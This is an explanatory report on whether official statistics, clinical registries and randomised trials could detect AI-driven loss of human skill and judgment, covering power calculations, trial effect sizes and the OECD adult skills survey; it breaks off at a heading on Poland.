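# Which existing statistics could detect AI-driven erosion of human skill and judgment

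## What skill erosion is and what a statistic needs to show it

Skill erosion is a decline in what people can do by themselves once a machine does part of their work. People worried about it before computers existed, but in the past few years the worry has centred on AI systems that write, diagnose, program and summarise, because these systems take over work that people used to learn from. Governments, schools, hospitals and professional bodies already collect extensive data on how well people read, calculate, diagnose and forecast. The question is whether any of these data would show skill erosion if it were happening.

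Most official statistics would miss AI-driven erosion of skill and judgment or detect it too late, because they either measure something other than what people can do without AI or come out long after the skills have changed. A few clinical registries come closest to detecting it in time, above all those that count what doctors find during colonoscopies.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, lists declining cognitive skills among the risks to human autonomy. The report acknowledges that its evidence is thin. It cites one clinical study in which, after some months of working with AI, doctors found fewer tumours without it than they had before, and a survey of 666 people in which heavier users of AI scored lower on a self-assessment of critical thinking. Individual losses of this kind might add up across a society,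 but the report says that "empirical methods to detect or measure such aggregate effects are lacking".

### Losing a skill, never gaining it, and not needing it

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice, as when a radiologist reads scans with software for five years and then struggles without it. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because a tool did the work that would have taught it, as when a trainee who has had the software from the first day never learns to read a scan alone. Medical writers such as Greengrass (2026, *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*) add mis-skilling, in which a clinician learns the AI's mistakes and carries them into later reasoning.

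Deskilling and never-skilling call for different comparisons. Deskilling shows when the same person does worse than before. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, ranks it the most visible of these harms because the person's new results can be compared with earlier ones. That comparison is possible only if testing continues. Never-skilling leaves no earlier result, so detecting it requires comparing this year's beginners with those of an earlier year at the same stage of training, and the two groups will differ in many ways besides AI. The evidence for never-skilling is also weaker. Monnerat, in *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education*, calls it "a risk model and research agenda, not a proven phenomenon".

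Neither is the same as a job that demands less skill, although "deskilling" is the common word for that too. El Tarhouny and Farghaly (2026), in *Deskilling dilemma*, use both senses in consecutive sentences, first for the lower skill that a task requires and then for the fading of a doctor's own clinical reasoning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which automating the more expert tasks in a job lowers its skill requirements, opens it to more people and reduces its wages. These changes in the job don't show what the people in it can still do.

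Workers can keep a skill for years after automation takes over the tasks that used it, though they may lose it later. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge noted that former manual operators were monitoring the automated plants of the day, which were "riding on their skills". Later generations could not be expected to have those skills. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study of accountants who had relied on automated (non-AI) software for more than a decade. When the software was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine parts of their work.

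### With the machine and without it

Unassisted performance is how well a person does a task without AI, and assisted performance is how well a person and an AI do it together. The two can move in opposite directions, which causes most of the difficulty in using existing statistics to detect skill erosion.

Suppose a doctor finds at least one precancerous growth in 28 of every 100 colonoscopies. The hospital installs an AI system that marks suspicious tissue on the screen, and the doctor's rate rises to 34 in 100 when using it. Two years later, the doctor finds growths in 23 of every 100 procedures done while the system is down. If the system runs in nine out of ten procedures, the doctor's overall rate has risen from 28 to about 33 in 100, and the hospital's annual figures show an improvement. Most patients do benefit, but the doctor's unassisted rate has fallen by 5 points.

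These numbers are made up, but studies have reported something like each half of the pattern. Scientific American describes a Polish study in which unassisted detection fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI was introduced, though the cause of the drop remains in dispute. In *Will AI stretch our minds—or stunt them?*, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah compares that study with an analysis of 24,000 patients in which AI assistance raised overall detection by roughly a fifth.

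Gan and Gan (2026), an economist and an AI-safety researcher, point out in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that one measurement taken while a person is using the tool cannot show whether they are learning the skill or losing it. Research on learning adds to the difficulty. Greengrass notes that the conditions that make practice effortful can also help people retain what they learn, so an easy session with the tool is poor evidence of how much skill will remain afterwards.

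### What judgment adds

Skill in the narrow sense is the ability to produce a right answer. Judgment also includes recognizing when an answer is wrong, whether one's own or a machine's, and knowing how sure to be. This last ability can be measured as calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Well-calibrated people who say they are 80% sure are right about eight times in ten.

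A person can lose judgment and keep the narrower skill. Greengrass worries about doctors who hand over to AI both the diagnosis and the decision about whether it is good enough. Cottingham (2026), writing in a medical journal, reports a research team's proposal that never-skilling can happen in several ways. On this account, some learners never develop the reasoning because AI supplies the answers, while others cannot tell when to trust an output and when to verify it, or stop noticing their own uncertainty.

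The number of errors people catch is a poor measure of their judgment, because anyone can catch more errors by objecting to more things. In a numerical illustration by Gan and Gan, if reviewers raise false alarms on 20% of sound work instead of 5%, the share of errors they catch rises from 21.5% to 50.6% with no gain in skill. A statistic on judgment therefore needs to include false alarms as well as errors caught, and ideally a record of how confident people were.

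### Whether the loss matters

One side of this dispute argues that people will still have to check the output of AI systems, carry on when those systems fail, and train successors, all of which require people who can do the work themselves. In Bainbridge's classic version of the argument, an operator takes over from an automatic system when something has already gone wrong, and so needs to be more skilled than average after a long stretch with little practice. The economic model in *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) describes the same paradox, in which more reliable AI reduces both the need for human skill and the opportunities to maintain it through practice.

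Gan and Gan illustrate the effect of skill loss with a calculation based on chosen assumptions, not observations of a real firm. An organisation with an excellent automated checker catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works and 21.5% when it first fails. An organisation with a weaker checker catches 86.8% and 75.0%. The managers in the model foresee the loss of skill but decide that routine practice is not worth the cost. Because retraining starts immediately in the model, the gap between the two organisations narrows to 6 points within ten periods. The Week's *‘Deskilling’* relays a more ordinary concern, that many health systems lack AI tools, so a doctor who changes employer may have to work without them.

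Others argue that losing skills to technology can be acceptable. Calculators displaced mental arithmetic, satellite navigation displaced the sextant, and writing displaced feats of memory that oral cultures took for granted. Appiah considers most such losses benign over the long run because overall performance improved each time. Some measurements support this view. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculator use improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. It also cites a pooled analysis of more than 400,000 older adults in which people who used more technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment, though healthier people may use more technology. The physician Samir Grover goes further and argues that some never-skilling is acceptable, because insisting on manual performance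 is inefficient where a safe automated alternative exists.

Margondai and colleagues hypothesize that generative AI might break the pattern because earlier tools took over storage and calculation, while generative systems take over the composing of thought. A plainer difference is that pupils aren't responsible for catching a calculator's mistakes. The calculator record is decent evidence that people can benefit from handing over a routine operation, but much weaker evidence about work in which the person must also catch the machine's mistakes.

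The sides disagree less than it seems. Appiah accepts that some skills are reserves, rarely needed but vital when things go wrong. His example is the US Naval Academy, which brought back basic celestial navigation out of concern about GPS jamming. But on this view, not everyone needs a reserve skill, as long as some people have it. Others want everyone to have a minimum set of skills. In *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, published in Communications of the ACM, the information scientist Kevin Crowston proposes "non-negotiable" skills such as verifying a calculation, writing clearly and analysing information.

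The best statistic to use depends on which of these is right. A national average suits a skill that everyone should keep. For a reserve skill, the useful number is a count of the people who can still do the job alone. An average could fall a long way without that count becoming dangerously low, or hold steady while the last few experts retire. Either statistic has to measure people working without AI.

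### Five tests for a statistic

The same five questions apply to a school test, a cancer registry and a forecasting tournament.

1. **Is performance unassisted?** A supervised examination without devices passes. A take-home essay fails, and so does a court filing or a hospital's overall detection rate once AI is in the room. Figures from before AI spread pass by default, which makes them useful as a baseline and nothing more.

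2. **Do the data include AI exposure?** AI exposure is how much a person, job or workplace uses AI for the skill in question. Without it, a fall in scores has no particular connection to AI. Such data are scarce: according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most labour-market studies fall back on proxies for use. Even aviation, which has worried about this for decades, has had the same gap. Gan and Gan recount a 2016 audit which found that the US aviation regulator was poorly placed to determine how often pilots fly manually. A simple yes or no may also be too coarse, since *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with AI assistants, ties deskilling to how people use the tool and how much of the thinking they ask it to do.

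3. **How long is the lag?** The lag is the time between a change in skill and the publication of a figure that could show it. In December 2024 some 30% of US workers used general-purpose AI, and about half a year later 46% did, on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s figures, so a result that is two years old may describe a rather different workforce. Jacob Sherson, who directs a centre for hybrid intelligence at Aarhus University, told Communications of the ACM that deskilling "will be visible only in hindsight". Shorter lags would make that less true.

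4. **Which confounds move the figure?** A confound is something other than AI that moves the same figure at the same time: school closures, migration, a new test format, a sicker group of patients. The usual defence is a comparison with similar people who use less AI, which is impossible if nobody recorded exposure. It is also imperfect where people choose for themselves how much to use, because those who lean on AI most may have been weaker, or busier, to begin with.

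5. **What is the minimum detectable change?** This is the smallest true change that the statistic would usually reveal. It depends on the amount of data and on luck, and it needs some arithmetic.

### Standard error, power and the smallest visible loss

Any figure from a sample is partly due to chance. If you test 1,000 people this week and another 1,000 next week, the two averages will differ even if nobody's ability has changed. The standard error is the typical size of the chance difference between a sample's result and the true value. For a percentage it is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the proportion and n is the number of cases. A change between two periods includes the chance error of both samples, so with samples of equal size its standard error is about 1.4 times that of either one.

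Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect a real change. By convention, analysts call a change significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time, which means the observed change must exceed 1.96 standard errors. If the true change is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed change will exceed that threshold only about half the time, because random error is as likely to lower the estimate as to raise it. For an 80% chance of detection, the true change must be 0.84 standard errors larger. The minimum detectable change is therefore 2.8 times the standard error of the change.

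For a detection rate of about 25%, with independent procedures and equal numbers before and after, the arithmetic gives:

| Colonoscopies in each period | Standard error of the change | Minimum detectable change |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 3.9 points | 10.8 points |
| 1,000 | 1.9 points | 5.4 points |
| 10,000 | 0.6 points | 1.7 points |
| 100,000 | 0.2 points | 0.5 points |

Halving the smallest loss a statistic can detect takes four times as much data. A doctor who does 250 colonoscopies a year and whose detection rate falls from 28 per hundred to 23 would probably not be able to tell from two years of their own figures, while a registry that pools thousands of procedures could easily detect an average fall of that size.

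A finding of "no significant decline" therefore means little unless we know how large a decline the data could have shown. With 1,000 procedures in each period, a real loss of 2 points would usually go undetected. When it was detected, the estimate would be much too large, because only an observed decline of at least about 3.8 points is significant at that sample size. Small studies of skill loss are therefore prone to missing real losses and exaggerating the ones they find.

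Collecting more data reduces sampling error but not bias from confounding. Tests that change from one edition to the next also have linking error, the extra uncertainty in a trend that comes from placing two editions on one scale. Linking error depends on the questions the editions share, so testing more people does not reduce it. It has to be included in the standard error before multiplying by 2.8.

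## How large a loss experiments suggest, and how much of it a national average would show

In randomised trials where people could get finished answers from an AI system, they mostly did 0.2 to 0.45 standard deviations worse in later work without it than people who had never had it. Where the AI gave explanations or hints instead, later scores mostly held steady or rose. Losses as large as those seen with finished answers would matter to the people who suffered them, but if only a fifth of adults did, a national average might fall by as little as 0.03 standard deviations.

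Researchers can compare trials that use different tests by expressing the results in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around their average and, unlike the standard error, it doesn't shrink when researchers test more people. If scores follow a bell curve, a loss of 0.3 standard deviations moves someone from the 50th percentile to about the 38th.

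### Trials in which people did worse without the AI

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils practised and then took a closed-book exam on very similar problems. During practice, randomly chosen classes had an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4, while others had only their books and notes. The chat classes scored 48% higher than the book classes in practice and 17% lower in the exam.

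The 17% loss sounds larger than it is because the book classes averaged only 0.32 on an exam marked from 0 to 1. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives a loss of 0.054 and a control group standard deviation of 0.277, so the effect was about 0.19 standard deviations. GPT-4 got the practice problems right only about half the time, but the researchers think its mistakes did less damage than the pupils' habit of asking it for solutions. The pupils did not believe they had learned less.

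*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments of about 15 minutes each, with a total of 1,222 people in the US. In one, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, and some had GPT-5 in a sidebar that would give the solution on request. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. The AI group solved 57% of these and the control group 74%, a gap of 0.45 standard deviations.

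That figure is probably too high. The researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, and weak participants could solve three with the AI's help. When they repeated the experiment, they screened people with an unassisted pretest, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%, or 0.20 standard deviations. The remaining experiment tested reading comprehension in 168 people and found 76% against 89%, or 0.42 standard deviations.

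Some of this gap comes from reduced effort. Participants could skip problems without penalty, and those who had used AI skipped more. In all three experiments the extra skipping was about half as large as the shortfall in solved problems, although in the repeat it was small enough to be due to chance. Some of the people who skipped would have failed anyway, so the extra skipping can't simply be subtracted from the shortfall. A quarter of an hour is too short for people to forget fractions, but the control group had just practised alone and the AI group had not. The experiments therefore measured some mixture of missed practice and less willingness to try. Either effect might disappear overnight or build up over years of daily use.

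The largest loss comes from a trial of programmers in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). The trial gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a Python library (a package of ready-made code) that none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. On a 27-point quiz taken afterwards without AI, this half scored 4.15 points lower than the other half, or 0.74 standard deviations. The gap appeared at every level of experience, including among people with seven or more years of programming.

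With 26 people in each group, though, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.78 standard deviations or more, so the direction of the result is more believable than its size. Shen and Tamkin's pilots also show how hard it is to measure unassisted performance online. On one platform, 25% to 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, even after the researchers made the instructions stricter.

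Few trials tested people again after a delay. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) studied 55 students. Straight after the session, 85% of those who had worked without AI could accurately recall a line of code, compared with 48% of those who had used it. By the later test, the share who could recall no line at all had risen from 24% to 41% in the AI group and stayed at 4% in the other. Remembering a line of code is a small part of knowing how to program. The researcher André Barcaui set a harder test in a trial of 120 students, described in Fan's review *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026). In a surprise test after 45 days, students who had studied with unrestricted use of a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way.

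### Trials in which AI helped or did no harm

The Turkish trial had a third group, whose version of GPT-4 came with the correct solutions, a list of common mistakes and instructions to give hints without revealing the answer. These pupils' practice scores were more than double those of the book classes, but their exam scores were almost the same. The safeguards prevented the harm, but the pupils did not learn measurably more than the book classes.

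Other trials found gains. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a mathematics study with 274 participants, people who received hints written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for people who received no help. Fan describes a trial in which 968 adults practised empathic communication themselves while an AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most of the measures.

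The best evidence about ordinary chatbots comes from *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), in which 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College had 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students with access to AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test taken immediately afterwards without it. Excluding students who admitted breaking the rules on that test reduces the gain to 0.15. A week later, when no one broke the rules, the students who had had access to AI were still 0.21 standard deviations ahead, although a gap of that size could plausibly be chance.

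| Trial | Time with AI | Test without AI | Effect in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, ordinary chat | Practice in four 90-minute sessions | Same session | −0.19 | −0.35 to −0.04 |
| Bastani and colleagues, hints only | Practice in four 90-minute sessions | Same session | −0.01 | −0.11 to 0.08 |
| Liu and colleagues, fractions | Under 15 minutes | Immediately | −0.45 | −0.69 to −0.22 |
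| Liu and colleagues, fractions repeated | Under 15 minutes | Immediately | −0.20 | −0.36 to −0.03 |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | Under 15 minutes | Immediately | −0.42 | −0.73 to −0.11 |
| Shen and Tamkin | Up to 35 minutes | Immediately | −0.74 | −1.30 to −0.18 |
| Contractor and Reyes | Up to 35 minutes | Immediately | +0.28 | 0.04 to 0.52 |
| Contractor and Reyes | Up to 35 minutes | One week later | +0.21 | −0.02 to 0.44 |

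The intervals for Liu and colleagues are their own. The others follow approximately from the standard errors, p-values and group sizes in the papers.

Contractor and Reyes also averaged 14 other experiments and found a gain of 0.19 standard deviations. For comparison, they cite a median effect of 0.10 across 747 trials of educational programmes of all kinds. But the average is a poor guide to everyday use because many of the experiments tested specially designed tutors.

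How people use the AI seems to explain much of the disagreement. In the repeated fractions experiment, participants who said they had asked for hints did about as well as the control group, while those who had asked for answers solved only 65% of the final problems. Among Shen and Tamkin's programmers, the groups that asked for explanations averaged 65% or more on the quiz, while the groups that relied on the AI to write or fix their code averaged below 40%. But participants in both studies chose how to use the AI, and each group of programmers had only two to seven people. Six experiments collected by Contractor and Reyes provide stronger evidence, because researchers randomly selected which learners to steer towards doing more of the thinking themselves. Later test scores rose in four of the six, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations.

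How much students learn also depends on how long they work. Contractor and Reyes gave everyone the same 35 minutes, and both groups used nearly all of it. Outside a laboratory, students can stop when they finish the assignment. The programming students with ChatGPT took 16 minutes on average, compared with 24 for those without it. Students could therefore learn more per minute with AI and still end up knowing less than they would without it.

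### What short trials cannot show

Almost all of these trials test whether people learned something new, so they are evidence about never-skilling. A trial of deskilling would take people who already do a job well, give half of them AI for a year or more, and then take it away, but none of these trials did that. Liu and colleagues tested a skill that most adults already have, but they say they cannot tell whether the effect would last for hours or days, or whether daily use would make it larger.

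The trials also rarely let people practise before testing them again. Someone who does badly at first but recovers after an hour's practice has lost far less than someone who has to relearn the skill, yet both get the same score on a single test. The first attempt may be what counts for a surgeon in an emergency, but probably not for an office worker whose software is down for a week.

The programmers had to write questions to a chat assistant, and some spent several minutes thinking about what to ask. Shen and Tamkin expect larger losses from newer tools that don't require such questions. Fan concludes that the evidence doesn't support a claim about whole populations in either direction. Fan recommends designing studies of everyday use to detect effects of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, which would take thousands of participants.

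The longest study found much larger losses, but it was not randomised. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) used 30 months of records for 26,811 secondary pupils in one Chinese county, where about 80% of pupils were using AI by June 2025. It compared the change in pupils' scores after they started using AI with the change among pupils who never did. After six months, the users' homework scores had risen by 18% and their time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45, but their scores on monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%.

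That fall equals 1.4 standard deviations of pupils' average scores across subjects. Averages over seven to nine subjects vary less between pupils than scores in a single subject, so the loss in one subject is only about half as many standard deviations, or 0.7. Losses on the high-school and college entrance exams took about two years to reach their full size of 24% and 18%. If this is right, trials lasting an afternoon could miss most of the damage.

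The result is open to doubt because pupils reported only afterwards which month they had started using AI. They also chose when to start, and someone who is losing interest in school might turn to AI for that reason. Strömberg and colleagues reply that users and non-users had nearly identical scores beforehand, and that only five non-users had a fall as large as the users' average. This is a good answer to concerns about gradual differences between the groups. But 0.7 standard deviations is several times what most trials have found, and until someone repeats the study elsewhere, it makes more sense as the top of the plausible range than as a central estimate.

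### From individual losses to a national average

A loss among some people is diluted in a national average for two reasons: other people have not lost the skill, and the test may measure a different skill from the one they lost. A simple formula captures both:

**Change in the average = share of people heavily exposed × loss among them × fraction of the loss that carries over to the tested skill**

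Suppose that 20% of adults use AI heavily, that they lose 0.3 standard deviations of the skill they hand over, and that half of this loss carries over to the skill the test measures. The national average then falls by 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.03 standard deviations. On a scale with a standard deviation of 50, that is a fall of 1.5 points, while the heavy users have lost the equivalent of 15 points in the skill they handed over.

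All three inputs are assumptions. The loss of 0.3 is within the range found in trials where AI supplied answers. The 20% share takes into account that many people who use AI at work use it lightly. The carry-over of one half has the least supporting evidence.

A survey can detect a fall of 0.03 standard deviations with 80% power only if the standard error of the change is no more than 0.03 ÷ 2.8, or about 0.011 standard deviations. With simple random samples, that requires about 17,400 people in each edition, well above the usual national sample in the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills. Linking error would make the fall even harder to detect.

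The next table changes one input at a time, and then all three together. These values are assumptions too.

| Case | Share heavily exposed | Loss among them | Carry-over | Fall in the average | Points, if the standard deviation is 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 1.5 |
| Few heavy users | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.75 |
| Many heavy users | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 4.5 |
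| Small loss | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Large loss | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.07 | 3.5 |
| Little carry-over | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.006 | 0.3 |
| Full carry-over | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.06 | 3.0 |
| All three low | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| All three high | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.42 | 21 |

Because the inputs are multiplied together, the one with the widest plausible range affects the result most. Here that is carry-over, which varies tenfold and depends heavily on the choice of test. A person who no longer drafts their own reports may write worse but still read a bus timetable or work out a discount as well as ever.

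The Chinese data give a rough measure of how much of a loss carries over to a broader test. In June 2025, ninth-grade AI users' scores were down 14% on their regular exams, which covered recent lessons, and 7% on the broader entrance exam. For twelfth-graders the figures were 11% and 7%. So between a half and two thirds of the loss carried over, and the fraction was higher for pupils who had used AI for longer. Both exams covered the same school subjects, so the carry-over from a work skill to a general test of reading or numeracy is probably smaller.

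The loss is the only input that could be negative, which would mean a gain. If 20% of people lost 0.3 standard deviations by taking answers from AI, and another 30% gained 0.2 by using it as a tutor, the average would stay the same even though half the population had changed.

At the other extreme, losses as large as those in the Chinese county would be easy to see in a national average. If 80% of people are exposed, with a loss of 0.7 standard deviations and a carry-over of one half, the average falls by 0.28 standard deviations, or 14 points. A steady average is therefore good evidence against a loss that large, but almost no evidence against the smaller losses found in most trials.

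### Losses confined to experts or beginners

A national average dilutes a loss most when few people are affected. If one adult in a thousand lost a standard deviation of some expert skill, and their scores on a national test fell by as much, the average would fall by 0.05 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 50. In practice, their scores would hardly change. The Polish doctors whose detection rate without AI fell had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies, according to Scientific American, and no test of reading or arithmetic would have detected that decline.

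Beginners are more numerous, and general tests cover more of what they are supposed to be learning. Suppose that people in their first few years of work make up 5% of adults, that they have learned 0.5 standard deviations less than their predecessors, and that half of this loss carries over to general tests. The beginners' average score would fall by 12.5 points, but the national average would fall by only about 0.6 points, which no ordinary survey would detect.

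Analysing the beginners separately makes the effect 20 times larger, while the smaller sample raises the standard error only by a factor of the square root of 20, or about 4.5. The ratio of the effect to its standard error is therefore about 4.5 times higher. A survey of 5,000 adults would include about 250 beginners, just enough to detect a loss of this size if sampling were the only source of error.

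By the same arithmetic, comparing about 700 heavy users of AI in each edition would reveal as much in the starting case as comparing 17,400 people from the general population. But the right 700 are hard to find in the earlier edition, because most surveys question different people each time and nobody knows which adults in a pre-AI sample would later have become heavy users. Researchers could use occupation as a rough substitute, but following the same people over time would be better.

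An average can also hide different effects within one profession. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of patent lawyers by the economist David Autor and colleagues, in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unassisted work of senior lawyers but not of junior ones. A firm that looked only at its overall average could see a gain and miss that its junior lawyers had not improved.

Some common alternatives to the average can also hide losses. The news site The Decoder reports that in the Chinese county, the top third of pupils lost 24% and the bottom third 16%. A count of pupils who reach a basic standard would miss much of the loss among the strongest, who could fall a long way and still pass. The losses also ranged from about 5% for pupils who used AI for up to an hour a week to 30% for those who used it for five hours or more. A yes-or-no question about AI use would hide that difference.

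## The OECD Survey of Adult Skills

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an international test of adults' reading and arithmetic, the Survey of Adult Skills, also known as PIAAC. People take it under supervision, so it measures what they can do without AI. The latest interviews took place in 2022 and 2023, when public chatbots were just appearing. At the survey's usual pace, the next comparable results will come out around 2034. Even then, the survey could reliably detect a fall in one country's average literacy only if it was about 9 points or more. It would almost always miss a fall of 1.5 points, the starting case in the calculation above. Comparing occupations across many countries at once is much more likely to reveal a loss.

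### How the survey works

An interviewer visits each participant, usually at home, and asks about their education, work and daily life. The participant then takes a test on the interviewer's tablet while the interviewer supervises. In the latest edition, 160,000 people aged 16 to 65 took part in 31 countries, typically 4,000 to 6,000 in each.

The test covers literacy (understanding and evaluating written texts), numeracy (using and reasoning with mathematical information) and adaptive problem solving (reaching a goal when the situation changes along the way). Everyone starts with 16 fairly easy questions, and the software uses their answers to set the difficulty of later ones. Most people then take two of the three subjects, chosen at random, with no time limit. The average literacy score across OECD countries is 260 points, with a standard deviation of 55, according to the OECD's *Literacy,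 numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023*.

*The methodology of the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills* sets out the rules. Interviewers may encourage participants to keep going but may not help them with the answers. Participants may use a calculator, a notepad and a pen, so the survey already treats calculator use as a normal part of numeracy. An interviewer in the room is a much better safeguard against chatbot use than an on-screen instruction, which a quarter to a third of participants ignored in one pilot of the programming trial described earlier. This safeguard still depends on the interviewer paying attention.

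The test's coverage is the bigger limitation. According to *PIAAC Cycle 2 Methodology and Technical Notes*, from the US National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), it tests reading but not writing, and its tasks need no specialist knowledge. A loss of skill in drafting or programming would therefore show up only to the extent that it also weakens general reading or arithmetic.

The survey gives some indication of people's judgment as well as their skills. The latest literacy test puts more weight on whether people can evaluate the accuracy and relevance of what they read. Afterwards, participants say how hard they tried and how well they think they did. Comparing their self-assessments with their scores would give a rough measure of whether they know the limits of their ability.

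### A decade of change before AI

The OECD's *How adults’ proficiency in key information-processing skills has changed over the past decade* compares the 27 countries that took part in both editions, counting England and the Flemish part of Belgium as countries. For most, the tests were 11 years apart.

| | Rose | Stable | Fell | Largest rise | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literacy | 2 countries | 14 | 11 | Finland, 15 points | Poland, 31 points |
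| Numeracy | 8 countries | 12 | 7 | Finland and Singapore, 17 points | Lithuania, 22 points |

"Stable" here means that the change was too small to be statistically significant. For reasons explained below, a change in literacy must be at least about 6.4 points to be significant. A table from Spain's Ministry of Education shows a fall of 6 points in Japan and a rise of 5 in Sweden, so both countries count as stable.

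Hardly any of this can be due to chatbots. Interviews ran from 1 September 2022 to 6 August 2023, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Six countries, including France, Japan and Korea, had finished by the end of April 2023. Even people who tried ChatGPT in its first week had only months to lose a skill before their interview, whereas the changes in scores cover a decade.

The survey is a good baseline because it tested adults shortly before large numbers of people began using AI to read and write for them. The results also show how far averages move without AI. Over about a decade, changes in countries' average literacy scores ranged from a fall of 31 points to a rise of 15.

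### When the next results will come

The OECD published the 2022–23 results on 10 December 2024, 16 months after the last interviews. The survey runs every ten years, although the UK government's *Survey of Adult Skills 2023 PIAAC National Report for England* notes that Covid delayed this edition by a year. If the next edition keeps to that interval and takes as long to process, interviews will take place in 2032–33 and results will appear at the end of 2034, so a loss of skill in 2024 would take about ten years to appear in the survey.

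An earlier measurement is possible. *Second Cycle*, an OECD web page written before the 2024 results, mentions plans for another round of interviews between 2024 and 2029. But the extra rounds of the first edition mostly added new countries. A country that joins for the first time has no earlier score, so its results could not show whether skills had changed.

A country that repeats the test between the main rounds can better tell when a decline began. The United States did so in 2017, when its average literacy score was 271. By 2023 the score had fallen to 258, a drop that IES, the research arm of the US Department of Education, reports as 12 points because of rounding. The drop since the first American tests in 2012–14 is also 12 points, so practically all of it came after 2017.

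Even this timing is not certain, because the OECD changed the test between 2017 and 2023, and the share of people selected for the US survey who took part fell by half, from 56% to 28%.

### What else moves the scores

An ageing population lowers the average score even if nobody's skills change. Suppose people over 55 score 30 points lower than everyone else. If their share of the population rises by 5 percentage points, the average falls by 1.5 points, the same as the AI loss in the starting case. In Austria, Germany, Italy and Korea, the share of 55- to 65-year-olds rose by at least 5 percentage points.

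The OECD corrects for this by reweighting the 2023 sample, counting some participants more heavily than others so that the mix of ages, sexes and immigrant backgrounds matches that of the earlier sample. The fall in Austria's literacy score then shrinks from 11.9 points to 5.6, and France's from 6.7 to 5, and neither fall is still statistically significant. Scores in Norway and Sweden go from stable to rising.

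The correction covers only those three characteristics, so it doesn't remove the effect of rising education, which should have pushed scores up. It also relies on the survey's own samples to show how the population has changed, and those samples have become harder to trust because fewer people agree to take part.

The OECD aims for a response rate of 70%, which only Korea and the Slovak Republic reached in 2023. Between the two editions, the rate fell from 66% to 34% in Finland, from 59% to 28% in Canada, and from 59% to 38% in England, according to the OECD's *Relationship of the Survey of Adult Skills to other international adult skills surveys*. In Spain it rose from 48% to 61%.

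A low response rate does not distort the results if the people who refuse are as skilled as those who agree, but the people who refuse can't be tested. The best substitute is to look at the scores of people who were hard to reach. In the United States, the tenth of participants who responded at the first attempt scored 12 to 14 points below the overall average. Once NCES had included everyone who responded within four attempts, the average was within a point of the final figure. This suggests that nonresponse had little effect on the average only if the people who never took part resemble those who responded after many attempts.

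When the OECD weighted the sample in other ways to check the results, no country's average moved by more than 4 points. A 4-point error is small for most purposes, but it is more than twice the loss in the starting case. The OECD advises "high caution" about the results for Italy and Latvia, and "medium caution" for nine others, including the United States, Canada, Japan and England.

The test has also changed. Only 28 of the 80 literacy questions and 32 of the 80 numeracy questions come from the first edition. The new questions use more websites, interactive graphics and texts from several sources. The problem-solving test is entirely new, so it has no earlier results to compare with.

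The change of device seems to matter less. In the first edition, most people used laptops and about a quarter took the test on paper, whereas in 2023 everyone used a tablet. Questions used in both editions were about as difficult on a tablet as on a laptop, which is good evidence against a large effect.

The doorstep interview, also new, is a short questionnaire in 43 languages for people who don't speak the language of the test. The OECD estimates their scores from facts such as their age and schooling. The first edition gave such people no score, so including them now would create an artificial fall in scores, especially in Denmark, where they make up 5.3% of adults. The OECD leaves them out of all comparisons over time, which mostly solves the problem.

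A change in how the survey scores the weakest readers is harder to correct for. People who fail the 16 opening questions now take a test of basic reading and number skills that counts towards their score. In the first edition, the OECD estimated their scores from the opening questions and the questionnaire. The change barely affects national averages, but the UK government's report attributes the widening gap between strong and weak readers in most countries to changes in how the survey measures low literacy. The OECD's finding that the weakest readers account for most of the decline is therefore less reliable than the averages.

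### The 31-point fall in Poland

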